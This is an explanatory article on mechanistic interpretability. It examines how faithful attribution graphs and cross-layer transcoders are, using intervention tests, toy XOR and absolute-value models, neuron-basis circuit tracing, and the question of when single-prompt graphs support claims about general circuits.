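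Suppose a graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of some token. If researchers suppress A, they get the effect on B "for free", according to Ameisen and colleagues. The changes in C and in the output are a real test of the graph because the original model's MLPs have to pass the effect on. Lindsey and colleagues say the test can fail because the original model lacks the indirect connection or because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm the effect.

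In the acronym study, the weakening of "say D_" after the researchers suppressed "Digital" is therefore poor evidence. The weakening of "say DA_" is better evidence, to the extent that it came through "say D_". Even the drop in the logit for "DAG" is partly expected, because the word features have direct edges to the output. The Dallas swap is stronger evidence because the California features weren't active on the Dallas prompt, so its graph had no edges from them, and the researchers could predict the specific word that Haiku would produce.

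Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output because these are easy to interpret and constrained patching can't guarantee them. But the experiments freeze attention, which also affects the output. If suppressing a feature would normally change where Haiku attends, the experiments don't show the effect of that change.

### Steering strength and the choice of layer

Switching features off often isn't enough to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set them to negative multiples of their original values, and when they added features from another prompt, they often used activations well above normal. Hanna and colleagues did the same in their Dallas experiment on Gemma. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad hoc".

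They suspect that the features have the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture only part of the mechanism. A graph often contains many features with similar roles, so a supernode may include only some of them. The CLT's errors may carry more of the same information. Constrained patching also leaves out whatever a feature writes after the last layer of the patched range. Intervening more strongly on the known features would then make up for the missing part of the mechanism.

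But a strong push could also change the output through a route that the model hardly uses on normal text. To rule this out, researchers need to push equally hard on features that shouldn't matter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a control that uses random features from outside all the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer as the set under test. If pushing on the random set changed the answer just as often, the test would not support the labels.

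The choice of layer raises a similar concern. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layer ranges and report the one with the largest effect. This reasonably tests whether a feature can influence the output in the predicted direction, but it gives little evidence about whether the graph gets the size of the effect right. They acknowledge that their checks are "very coarse", since they usually change whole supernodes and look only at the direction of the result. Ideally, they say, a graph would let them predict the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

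### Tests on every feature in a graph

Ameisen and colleagues ran two tests on 20 prompts to go beyond hand-picked features. In the first, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence on the output predicted this change better than its direct edges did, and its direct edges predicted it better than the size of its activation. This supports using influence for pruning, at least compared with the simpler alternatives.

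The second test measured how features affect each other. The researchers again switched off each feature in the graph and recorded the relative change in every feature downstream. Influence and the size of the change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72. This statistic compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree perfectly. In the three example graphs the researchers plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse.

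Some of this encouraging agreement may come from the test's design. The patched range ran from the source feature's own layer to two layers above it, and direct effects on targets in that range are guaranteed. Testing only knock-on effects could have given a lower correlation. The correlation also doesn't capture the direction of each effect, because influence has no sign.

In a third test, on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. They made the same change to the residual stream of both models at one token position and recorded how the activations at each later layer differed from an unchanged run. They tried random directions, the encoder vectors of features, and changes caused by altering an earlier feature. These last changes are the most realistic, since random directions may hardly matter to the model and the replacement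 is most sensitive to encoder vectors.

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two numbers fit together. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the squared distance between them, divided by their squared length, is

$$2 - 2c = 2 - 1.6 = 0.4 .$$

The averages match those of a replacement response that is the right size but points about 37 degrees away from the original's, which is a fair approximation for a single step.

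The local replacement model's match to the original gets much worse over several layers. The direction drifts gradually, but the error in size can become what the researchers call "catastrophic", especially with larger CLTs. They suspect that frozen normalisation denominators cause this error. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream larger also makes the next layer divide it by a larger number, which limits the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Both models had frozen attention in this test, so it doesn't measure differences caused by shifts in attention.

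CLTs were not clearly more faithful than PLTs here. Their cosine similarities were about the same, and PLTs had a smaller squared error after one layer, although the errors of the largest PLTs grew slightly faster after that. The shorter paths in a CLT graph make it easier to read but apparently don't make individual steps more accurate.

Ameisen and colleagues admit that these results seem at odds with the success of their case studies. One difference is that a case study needs only a few selected features to move in the right direction, while this test compares all the activations and also counts errors in their size. A reader of a graph can therefore be reasonably confident in predictions about what happens a few layers later, but much less confident in predictions about the exact strength of an effect many layers later.

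### Tests by other researchers

One way to check that a mechanism isn't an artefact of the transcoder is to look for it without one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies using the original neurons of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct and reports analogous results. The ADAG system, which also uses Llama's neurons, found a recognisable Dallas circuit too. These results make it less likely that only a transcoder would produce the intermediate step, but they don't show that Haiku's graph is right, since Llama is a different model.

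Another option is to use a task whose mechanism researchers already know. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, applying a CLT to GPT-2 on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had studied this behaviour without transcoders. Goodfire found interpretable CLT features that help with the task, but many of them respond only to a narrow set of years, and the resulting account of the mechanism differs somewhat from the earlier one. Goodfire considers the replication successful and says it also hints at differences in how sparse replacements break up a computation.

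Mazur and colleagues ran stricter interventions on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. They changed features while the rest of the model, including attention, ran normally, and judged the effect on the finished image. In ten experiments, people labelled pairs of images without knowing which came from the altered model. The researchers also compared ways of choosing features to correct a color that the model tends to give an object regardless of the prompt. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graph therefore helped to find features that worked, which is a more demanding test than confirming an edge.

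The most critical test so far comes from a different case study, in which Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku ends the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break before the second line, which suggests that Haiku picks possible rhymes in advance. They then suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different positions in the text. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

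In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six CLTs in seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. In every combination, the intervention worked at only one position, as in Haiku. But that position was the last token of the prompt or, in one case, the token before it, where the model was about to produce the rhyme. Intervening at the line breaks had no effect. The new word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

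Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, but it was far smaller than that of the rhyme features. On Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of the word it promotes above 0.000004. Jacopin concludes that the peak's location mostly shows where an intervention has the most direct path to the output, and that only the peak's height distinguishes rhyme features from random ones. A position sweep with a single sharp peak is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless it includes a random control.

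Other experiments let the models write the whole line. When Jacopin steered at the line break, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Replacing the entire residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem that had a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. This experiment doesn't use a transcoder, so it suggests that these small models really don't keep a plan at the line break.

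This doesn't refute the finding about Haiku, and Jacopin doesn't say it does. Haiku is far larger, and intervening on it worked several words before the rhyme, where a direct push on the output can't explain the result. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote rather than from attribution graphs, so most of the tests could have missed features that represent a plan in some other way. Jacopin says no tool could compute such graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware, although Hanna and colleagues had computed the Dallas graph for one of the same models, using a CLT with 2.5 million features.

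The study does show that the results depend heavily on choices the Haiku paper does not report. Lindsey and colleagues give no steering strength for the poem experiment, and in Jacopin's tests the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. In one combination, injecting a different feature changed the largest increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to more than 33,000-fold. Haiku and its CLT are proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat the original experiment in full.

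## How a replacement can match the model by a different mechanism

Two experiments on toy models show that a transcoder can match a network's outputs but compute them differently. Researchers who write a small network by hand know every step it takes, so they can train a transcoder on it and check whether the transcoder takes the same steps. The mechanisms inside Haiku and Gemma aren't fully known, so when an experiment on either model contradicts a graph, researchers can't compare the graph with the right mechanism to find the error.

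### Memorising a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a network that takes absolute values. It receives a list of numbers $x$ and uses two neurons for each entry, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The training inputs are lists in which each entry has a set probability of being a random number between −1 and 1 and is otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on these inputs learns features that are almost identical to the network's neurons.

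Olah then made one particular input come up again and again: $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. It detects $p$ and outputs $p$, so Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The features for the first three entries also shifted so that they no longer activate on $p$. The network itself doesn't treat $p$ as special. It processes the three ones separately, as it would in any other list, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network never did.

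The replacement learns a datapoint feature because of the sparsity penalty. Processing $p$ the way the network does takes three active features, while one datapoint feature is enough, so using it lowers the penalty. If $p$ is rare, the reduction is too small to matter, but it grows with every repetition of $p$. Olah varied the frequency of $p$ and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determines whether datapoint features form.

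With the invented values $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the datapoint feature has an activation of 3 − 2 = 1 on $p$, so it correctly outputs a 1 in each of the first three places. If the first entry of $p$ is lowered to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature's activation falls to 0.9 and it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A graph computed on $p$ would therefore show each output depending on all three inputs, when in the network it depends on only one. Comparing outputs on $p$ wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the network and the feature give the same outputs there.

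The mistake does show up in the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes with each input. On $p$, the network's Jacobian is nonzero only on the diagonal, whereas the datapoint feature fills a whole three-by-three block. Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the difference between the two,

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive for a real model, but it is enough to compare how the two act on random vectors, since this gives the same result on average, up to a constant. The penalty got rid of the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three entries remained slightly off.

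Olah doesn't claim the new penalty is ideal. A transcoder could satisfy it with features that have large weights but very negative biases, which would supply the right derivatives while barely activating. An exact match may not be desirable in a real model either. If ten neurons jointly represent a feature, they also respond slightly to the other things they represent, and a transcoder shouldn't copy those responses. Olah describes the note as very preliminary, like a colleague's early results at a lab meeting.

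The note also argues that a transcoder's mechanism can't differ too much from the model's, because the transcoder has to predict the right result after every MLP. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after each step would probably be the same program. This argument is more reassuring about PLTs than about CLTs, because a CLT can produce the output of a late MLP with features that read the residual stream many layers earlier.

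### Two steps turned into a lookup table

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appears in the programme of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows this happening. The researchers built a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The four neurons in the first layer compute the XORs:

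$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. A single neuron in the second layer then computes the AND:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

It equals 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

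The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used only eight first-layer features and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write the outputs of both layers at once. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false and cancel what the first four would otherwise contribute. The CLT had turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table, while PLTs trained on the same network kept both steps, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

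The CLT's version incorrectly predicts the result of a simple experiment. Suppose an input gives $e = 1$, $g = 1$ and therefore $i = 1$. Setting $e$ to zero between the two layers makes the original network compute ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so the answer changes to false. In the CLT's version, $i$ comes directly from the inputs, so it stays at 1. The usual scores would not reveal this difference. Because the reconstruction is perfect, the error nodes are all zero, and the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1.

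A lookup table is practical here only because the problem is small. If the expression joined ten XORs instead of two, a network could compute it in the same way with 21 neurons, but 1,024 inputs would make it true, and the table would need a feature for each. The researchers acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible in higher dimensions. But the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how many exist, so a CLT with millions of features could have many that each handle a special case.

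### Why extra decoders cost so little

A CLT needs active features in both layers to represent the two steps as they are, but it can skip the second step just by giving its first-layer features another decoder vector. The extra decoder vector adds much less to the sparsity penalty than an extra active feature would.

Some CLTs simply limit the number of active features. Under that rule, extra decoders are free. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does depend on the size of the decoders, but it takes the norm of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 for each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$, not 9. The tanh function then flattens even this difference. Suppose that the quantity inside the tanh is 1 for a feature that writes to one layer. The penalties, in units of $\lambda$, are then:

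| Arrangement | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | tanh(1) | 0.76 |
| One feature writing to nine layers | tanh(3) | 0.995 |
| Nine features writing to one layer each | 9 × tanh(1) | 6.9 |

Extending an active feature from one layer to nine adds about 0.23 to the sparsity penalty, while activating one new feature in a later layer adds 0.76. The training objective measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't distinguish between removing repeated work and removing a step that the model really takes.

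The researchers think the most promising remedy, which they hadn't tested, is to take each decoder's norm separately and add them up, so that writing to nine layers counts as 9 instead of 3. Someone who informally tried this on CLTs for Qwen-3 saw little change in how activity was distributed over the layers. A possible reason is that the penalty has already levelled off, since tanh(9) is 1.0, hardly more than tanh(3). Applying the tanh to each layer's norm before adding them up would raise the penalty to 6.9, but it would also remove the incentive to merge repeated features, which is the reason for using a CLT.

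### Signs of depth collapse in language models

If real CLTs skip steps too, their active features should be concentrated in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer and 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

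They also computed attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using the CLT from the circuit-tracer project and PLTs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection. For each graph, they added up the positive edges by the layer at which the source feature reads. With PLTs, the total grew steadily from layer to layer, whereas with the CLT almost all of it came from the first two layers. The researchers report 60 prompts in their description of the experiment but 45 beside the plot, and they don't explain the difference. The contrast is so large that it probably doesn't depend on the missing 15.

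A bigger problem is that a CLT could produce both patterns without skipping anything. A feature that reads at layer 1 and writes to ten layers is counted only at layer 1. Suppose every MLP writes 12 concepts on some token, and each MLP after the first repeats nine from the layer before and adds three new ones. PLTs would need 12 active features in every layer. A CLT that merges only the repetitions would need 12 in the first layer and three in each of the others. After the first layer, the PLTs would therefore have four times as many active features, even though the CLT keeps every new concept in the layer where it first appears.

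Crediting each feature to the layers it writes to wouldn't reliably show whether the CLT had skipped a step either. In the XOR network, the lookup features write the final answer at the second layer, so the CLT would look normal by this count even though it had skipped a step. A better test is to intervene on the original model and block the later layer from using what the earlier one wrote. If the later layer then fails to produce its output, it was relying on an intermediate result.

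The result for Gemma is harder to explain by merging alone. That would require most of the concepts behind a prediction to be recognisable within two layers, before attention has combined much information from different words. But the sum includes every positive edge in the graph, so a few early features with very large activations could dominate it. The CLT and the PLTs also come from different teams, and differences in training could account for part of the gap.

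There is also evidence against a complete collapse. Hanna and colleagues found the Texas features in a CLT graph of Gemma, so an intermediate step survived there. The structure of a transformer also limits how much a CLT can skip. A feature reads the residual stream at one token position and one layer, so it can't use information that attention brings to that position in later layers. It can absorb several steps of computation on one word, but a step that depends on another word can only happen after attention has brought in that word's information.

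### The MIT licence

In one case, the choice of transcoder led to a different explanation of the same behaviour. The MIT licence, which accompanies a lot of software, lets users "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" it. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 100%. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recites the text from memory or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

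The PLT graph suggests Gemma does both. One group of features promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". Another responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. Together, they single out "sell". Some connections come directly from words in the licence, which may be the part that Gemma memorised.

The CLT graph also has a feature for words related to selling and another that activates exactly on the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from features in the first two layers, which represent individual tokens or are always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. In this graph, Gemma uses almost no grammatical information to recite the licence.

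Some evidence from outside the PLT graph supports the verb features. The researchers had a language model write 20 texts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the texts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers reversed the features at a strength of −0.7, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a made-up licence shifted the prediction towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

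This is decent evidence that Gemma can use these directions to control the form of a verb, on memorised text and elsewhere. It doesn't show how much they contribute when Gemma completes the real licence without intervention. The researchers accept that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the PLTs. The feature for commas in the licence resembles Olah's datapoint feature, and the licence is the kind of text that appears many times in training data. But a model that recites a text has memorised it in some form, so a feature specific to the licence may be accurate here.

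### What merging gains and loses

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are easiest to justify where a model repeats a step, as in the seven-step Copenhagen path. Their shorter paths are a benefit if the steps they leave out were repetitions, but you can't tell from the average path length whether they were.

The researchers suggest a way to tell amplification from new computation. If a later layer writes in the same direction as an earlier one, it is amplifying the same concept. If it reads the first concept and writes in a largely unrelated direction, it has computed something new, and merging the two layers hides a step. By this standard, one Copenhagen feature strengthening the next is amplification. But when a Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature, which in turn strengthens Copenhagen, the model is using one fact to retrieve another, and the CLT graph for that prompt hides those steps.

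Even the harmless kind of merging can lead to wrong predictions. If each layer amplifies the concept of Copenhagen because the previous one did, removing the concept from the residual stream halfway through should weaken everything that follows. But a CLT feature that read the stream at layer 1 would still write Copenhagen to the later layers. Predicting what a model would do after a change in the middle layers therefore requires the repetitions that make a PLT graph tedious to read.

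As a compromise, each feature could write only to the next few layers. The CLT could still merge short runs of repetition but couldn't jump from the start of the model to the end. It would also take less compute, because a CLT for a model with 80 layers needs 3,240 decoder matrices, while one whose features write to five layers each needs about 400. But training would still reward skipping steps within those five layers. Another option is to penalise uneven activity across layers, but this could force a CLT to activate spurious features in layers that do little.

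Olah's Jacobian penalty might also help. In the XOR network, the second layer's output changes with $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ whenever the expression is true. A CLT with no active features in that layer doesn't respond to them, so its Jacobian would be all zeros and the penalty would count against the shortcut. Olah tested the penalty only on a one-layer network.

### Whether a different mechanism matters if the outputs agree

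One response to the XOR result was that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. On this view, the demonstration needed inputs other than 1 and −1 to show that the CLT's outputs differ from the network's outside the training set. A related objection was that a single layer can compute this function, so it's unclear what a reader loses if the CLT shows the computation in one layer.

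The researchers agreed that a test on new inputs would be interesting, but held that faithfulness is the stronger requirement. Two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of the first would be wrong about the second. On the single layer, they said that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the problem, and that model used two steps.

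The critic is right that choosing between two accounts has little use if they agree on every input and every intervention. But this is much harder to achieve than agreement on inputs alone. The XOR example fails the test on an input that the CLT was trained on, because setting $e$ to zero changes the network's answer but not the CLT's. Researchers also use these graphs mainly through interventions inside the model. Whether a model calculates an intermediate result or looks up the answer is a question about mechanism, and a tool that tends to turn calculations into lookups is a poor choice for answering it.

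A wrong account of the mechanism on one prompt can also lead to wrong predictions about similar prompts. In Olah's example, the datapoint feature gives the wrong answer as soon as the input moves slightly away from $p$. Someone who studied the transcoder only on $p$ would have no reason to expect this.

### Tracing the model's own neurons

The surest way to avoid a replacement with a different mechanism is to graph the MLPs' own neurons instead. Such a graph has no reconstruction errors and can't contain a feature that is an artifact of the training penalty. Researchers mostly avoided these graphs because they expected them to be too dense to read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by the team at the research lab Transluce that later built ADAG, argues that this expectation came partly from comparing the wrong things.

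An MLP computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output vector. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders used the entries of this output vector. Nothing in particular makes a concept line up with a single entry, whereas each neuron applies its own nonlinearity, which makes individual neurons more likely to have a role. On Llama 3.1 8B, switching from output entries to neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

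The rest of the improvement came from a better way to calculate each neuron's contribution. The common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. The Transluce team used RelP, which needs one backward pass and freezes attention and normalisation much as an attribution graph does. Llama's neurons also multiply two signals, so RelP has to divide the credit between them. If the signals are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and multiplying each signal by its gradient gives 12 for each, or 24 in total. RelP halves both amounts so they add up to 12.

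The main test used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like" and not "likes". The team selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. When the team left about 200 neurons alone and set the rest to their average values, Llama preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Neuron circuits did about as well as SAE-feature circuits of the same size.

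However, the comparison was with SAEs, not CLTs, and subject–verb agreement is a fairly simple task. The connections are also less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the team needed around 100,000 edges to recover just over 80% of the effect. A person can't read a graph of that size without further pruning or grouping.

In their version of the Dallas circuit, RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. For every group except "state", changing the activations altered Llama's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. For instance, suppressing the Texas neurons led Llama to name the capitals of other states.

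The team also tested one neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about capitals, on 50 questions about state capitals. Adjusting this neuron alone could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

Some of the neurons' descriptions fit their groups less well. One of the two neurons in the Dallas group is mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". The team also excluded 12 neurons from its circuits by hand. Tracing neurons removes one source of error but leaves several others. The method still can't explain why a head attended where it did, it divides credit between multiplied signals by convention, and someone has to interpret and group the units.

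### Do most neurons have one job?

Neuron graphs would be much easier to read if most neurons had a single recognisable role, as Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata claimed in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, his preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B examined each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

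Cammarata helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of the 2020 paper that described InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the two share a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. He believes that most apparently unrelated responses arise through "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related cases during training. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

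He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and the larger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. The two percentages come from different tools and standards, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much more interpretable the neurons have turned out to be.

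IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Even if all of the "do it yourself" neuron's responses have a common origin, someone reading a graph needs to know whether the neuron responded on this prompt to a pair of letters or to home repairs, and they can't tell from a label that covers both.

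According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. A neuron that detects pointed objects could have a quite different function in combination with another neuron, and studying it alone wouldn't reveal this. Tracing can help because it follows how neurons act together on a prompt, but it covers only the combinations that occur on the prompts researchers choose to trace. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the companion paper with the technical details has not been published yet.

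## What a claim about a general circuit adds to a graph of one prompt

If the Dallas graph is right in every detail, Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step when it read that prompt. But nobody has traced most similar prompts, and Haiku could handle some of them differently.

### Claims of different strength

Someone who says that a model "has a circuit" for something could mean at least five different things.

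| Claim | In the Dallas case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism acted on this prompt | Haiku went through Texas on this sentence | Swapping Texas for California inside Haiku doesn't produce "Sacramento" |
| The model is capable of it | Haiku can combine two facts without writing down the first | Very little, since failing on some prompts doesn't rule out success on others |
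| It acts across a stated family of prompts | Haiku goes through the state for any large US city in a sentence of this form | A city in the family for which Haiku takes another route |
| The model's prompt-independent weights contain it | Texas features have a fixed positive connection to features that promote "Austin" | The fixed connection is weak or absent |
| It accounts for the behaviour wherever the behaviour occurs | Haiku always goes through the state to get from a city to a capital, in any wording or language | A single correct answer that Haiku reaches without the state |

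If a mechanism acted once, the model is capable of it, but a model can be capable of something that it rarely does, so the claims don't simply get stronger from top to bottom. Lindsey and colleagues switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" as planned rhymes in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the planned word in 70% of cases. This shows that Haiku can write towards a word when the features for it are active, but not how often it plans a rhyme without help. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

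Two features may have a strong fixed connection in the weights that never affects the model's behaviour because they are never active together. The last claim in the table looks too strong even for the original Dallas prompt, where a shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributes to the answer.

The third kind of claim, a general circuit claim, is that the same units, connected in the same way, produce a behaviour across a stated range of inputs. Without a stated range, nobody can say which prompt would count as a counterexample. Lindsey and colleagues came close to making such a claim about Haiku when they computed graphs for 200 harmful requests and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused.

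### From one graph to a general circuit

To get from a single graph to a general circuit, a researcher needs five premises:

1. The graph correctly describes the local replacement model.
2. The original model works the same way as the local replacement model on this prompt.
3. The same units carry the computation on other prompts.
4. The edges between those units persist when attention patterns and normalisation change.
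5. The prompts that researchers have studied represent the behaviour.

The first premise is true by construction for a full graph, though pruning and grouping can introduce mistakes. Intervention experiments test the second and support it fairly well for the direction of effects a few layers later. Together, these two premises establish only that the mechanism acted on one prompt. Repeating the Dallas interventions, even with perfect results, would provide almost no evidence about the other three premises.

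### Whether the same features recur

The third premise runs into a problem called feature splitting, in which a dictionary contains many narrow features where a person would expect one general one. If the label of a "say X" feature were accurate, the feature would be active whenever the model is about to produce X. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but didn't find one.

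Ameisen and colleagues repeated the test with dictionaries of five sizes, from 300,000 to 30 million features. In the smallest, one feature was active on six of the twelve prompts. In the largest, their plot of the overlaps shows that almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. A circuit that contains one of those features can't describe how Haiku arrives at "during" on any of the other eleven prompts.

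Training favours specialised features because the sparsity penalty counts only active features. Suppose a model promotes "during" in slightly different ways in sentences about wars and sentences about meals. A single shared feature can only approximate both. Two specialised features fit better, and the penalty doesn't rise because only one of them is active at a time. A larger dictionary has room for more of these specialised features and also leaves less of the computation in error nodes. The dictionaries that best explain single prompts therefore tend to have the features that recur least across prompts.

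A related problem is feature absorption, in which a feature that looks general fails to activate on some of the cases it seems to cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that excludes New York and Los Angeles because more specific features represent those two. Someone who found the general feature on a prompt about Dallas would have no reason to expect it to be missing on one about Los Angeles.

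Haiku itself may still have a general step for saying "during", because the splitting may exist only in the transcoder. In their multi-lab review, Lindsey and colleagues discuss addition, where this seems likely. Other research has found evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, which would be one procedure for all numbers. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain separate "lookup table" features for different combinations of inputs. The reviewers say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not the relations between representations.

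Some features recur in surprising places. Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active on tables of astronomical observations, where Haiku has to predict when a measurement ends, and on a citation from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume would have appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. In the graph for this citation, Lindsey and colleagues found five features they recognised from their graphs of simple arithmetic. When they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature has the same function there.

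The features that control whether Haiku declines to answer also affect its response to a different question. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, Haiku responds that it can't name one with confidence, and the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan prompt are inactive. When the researchers switched those features on strongly enough, Haiku gave the title of an invented work, "The Batson Principle". This is better evidence for a general mechanism than another intervention on the Jordan prompt would have been, because the researchers had found the features on a question about sport.

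However, finding the same feature on two prompts isn't enough to establish a general circuit, because the feature's role can change. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. The legal part of its meaning is irrelevant to the capital, but it could matter on a prompt about a court case. A feature can also have an extra effect in a new context. When Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 still push it towards answering "9", but they also activate other features that represent 9 as an intermediate result. A researcher who had seen these features only in plain sums would miss the second effect.

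The answer also depends on what counts as recurring. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed to be shared. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Treating every feature that is active on all three prompts as general across these languages is too lenient, since an active feature may contribute nothing to the answer. Requiring a feature to appear in all three graphs is probably too strict, since pruning can remove a feature that falls just slightly below the threshold.

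### Groups of features, and how to make them testable

One objection to the "during" test is that researchers make claims about supernodes, which are groups of similar features, and not about single features. The supernode "say during" might be active on all twelve prompts even if the active features in it differ from prompt to prompt. This objection is reasonable, and the swaps between languages support it. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the antonym features in all three languages with a group of synonym features from an English prompt, and Haiku answered with a synonym in the right language each time. However, the intervention required six times the features' normal activation.

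A claim about a general circuit can't fail if analysts can choose the members of a group after looking at each graph. Whenever Haiku says "during", something must have raised the logit for that word, and if any features did so, the analyst can add them to the group. The supernode "say during" will then be present on every prompt that Haiku completes with "during", whether Haiku has one mechanism for this or several unrelated ones.

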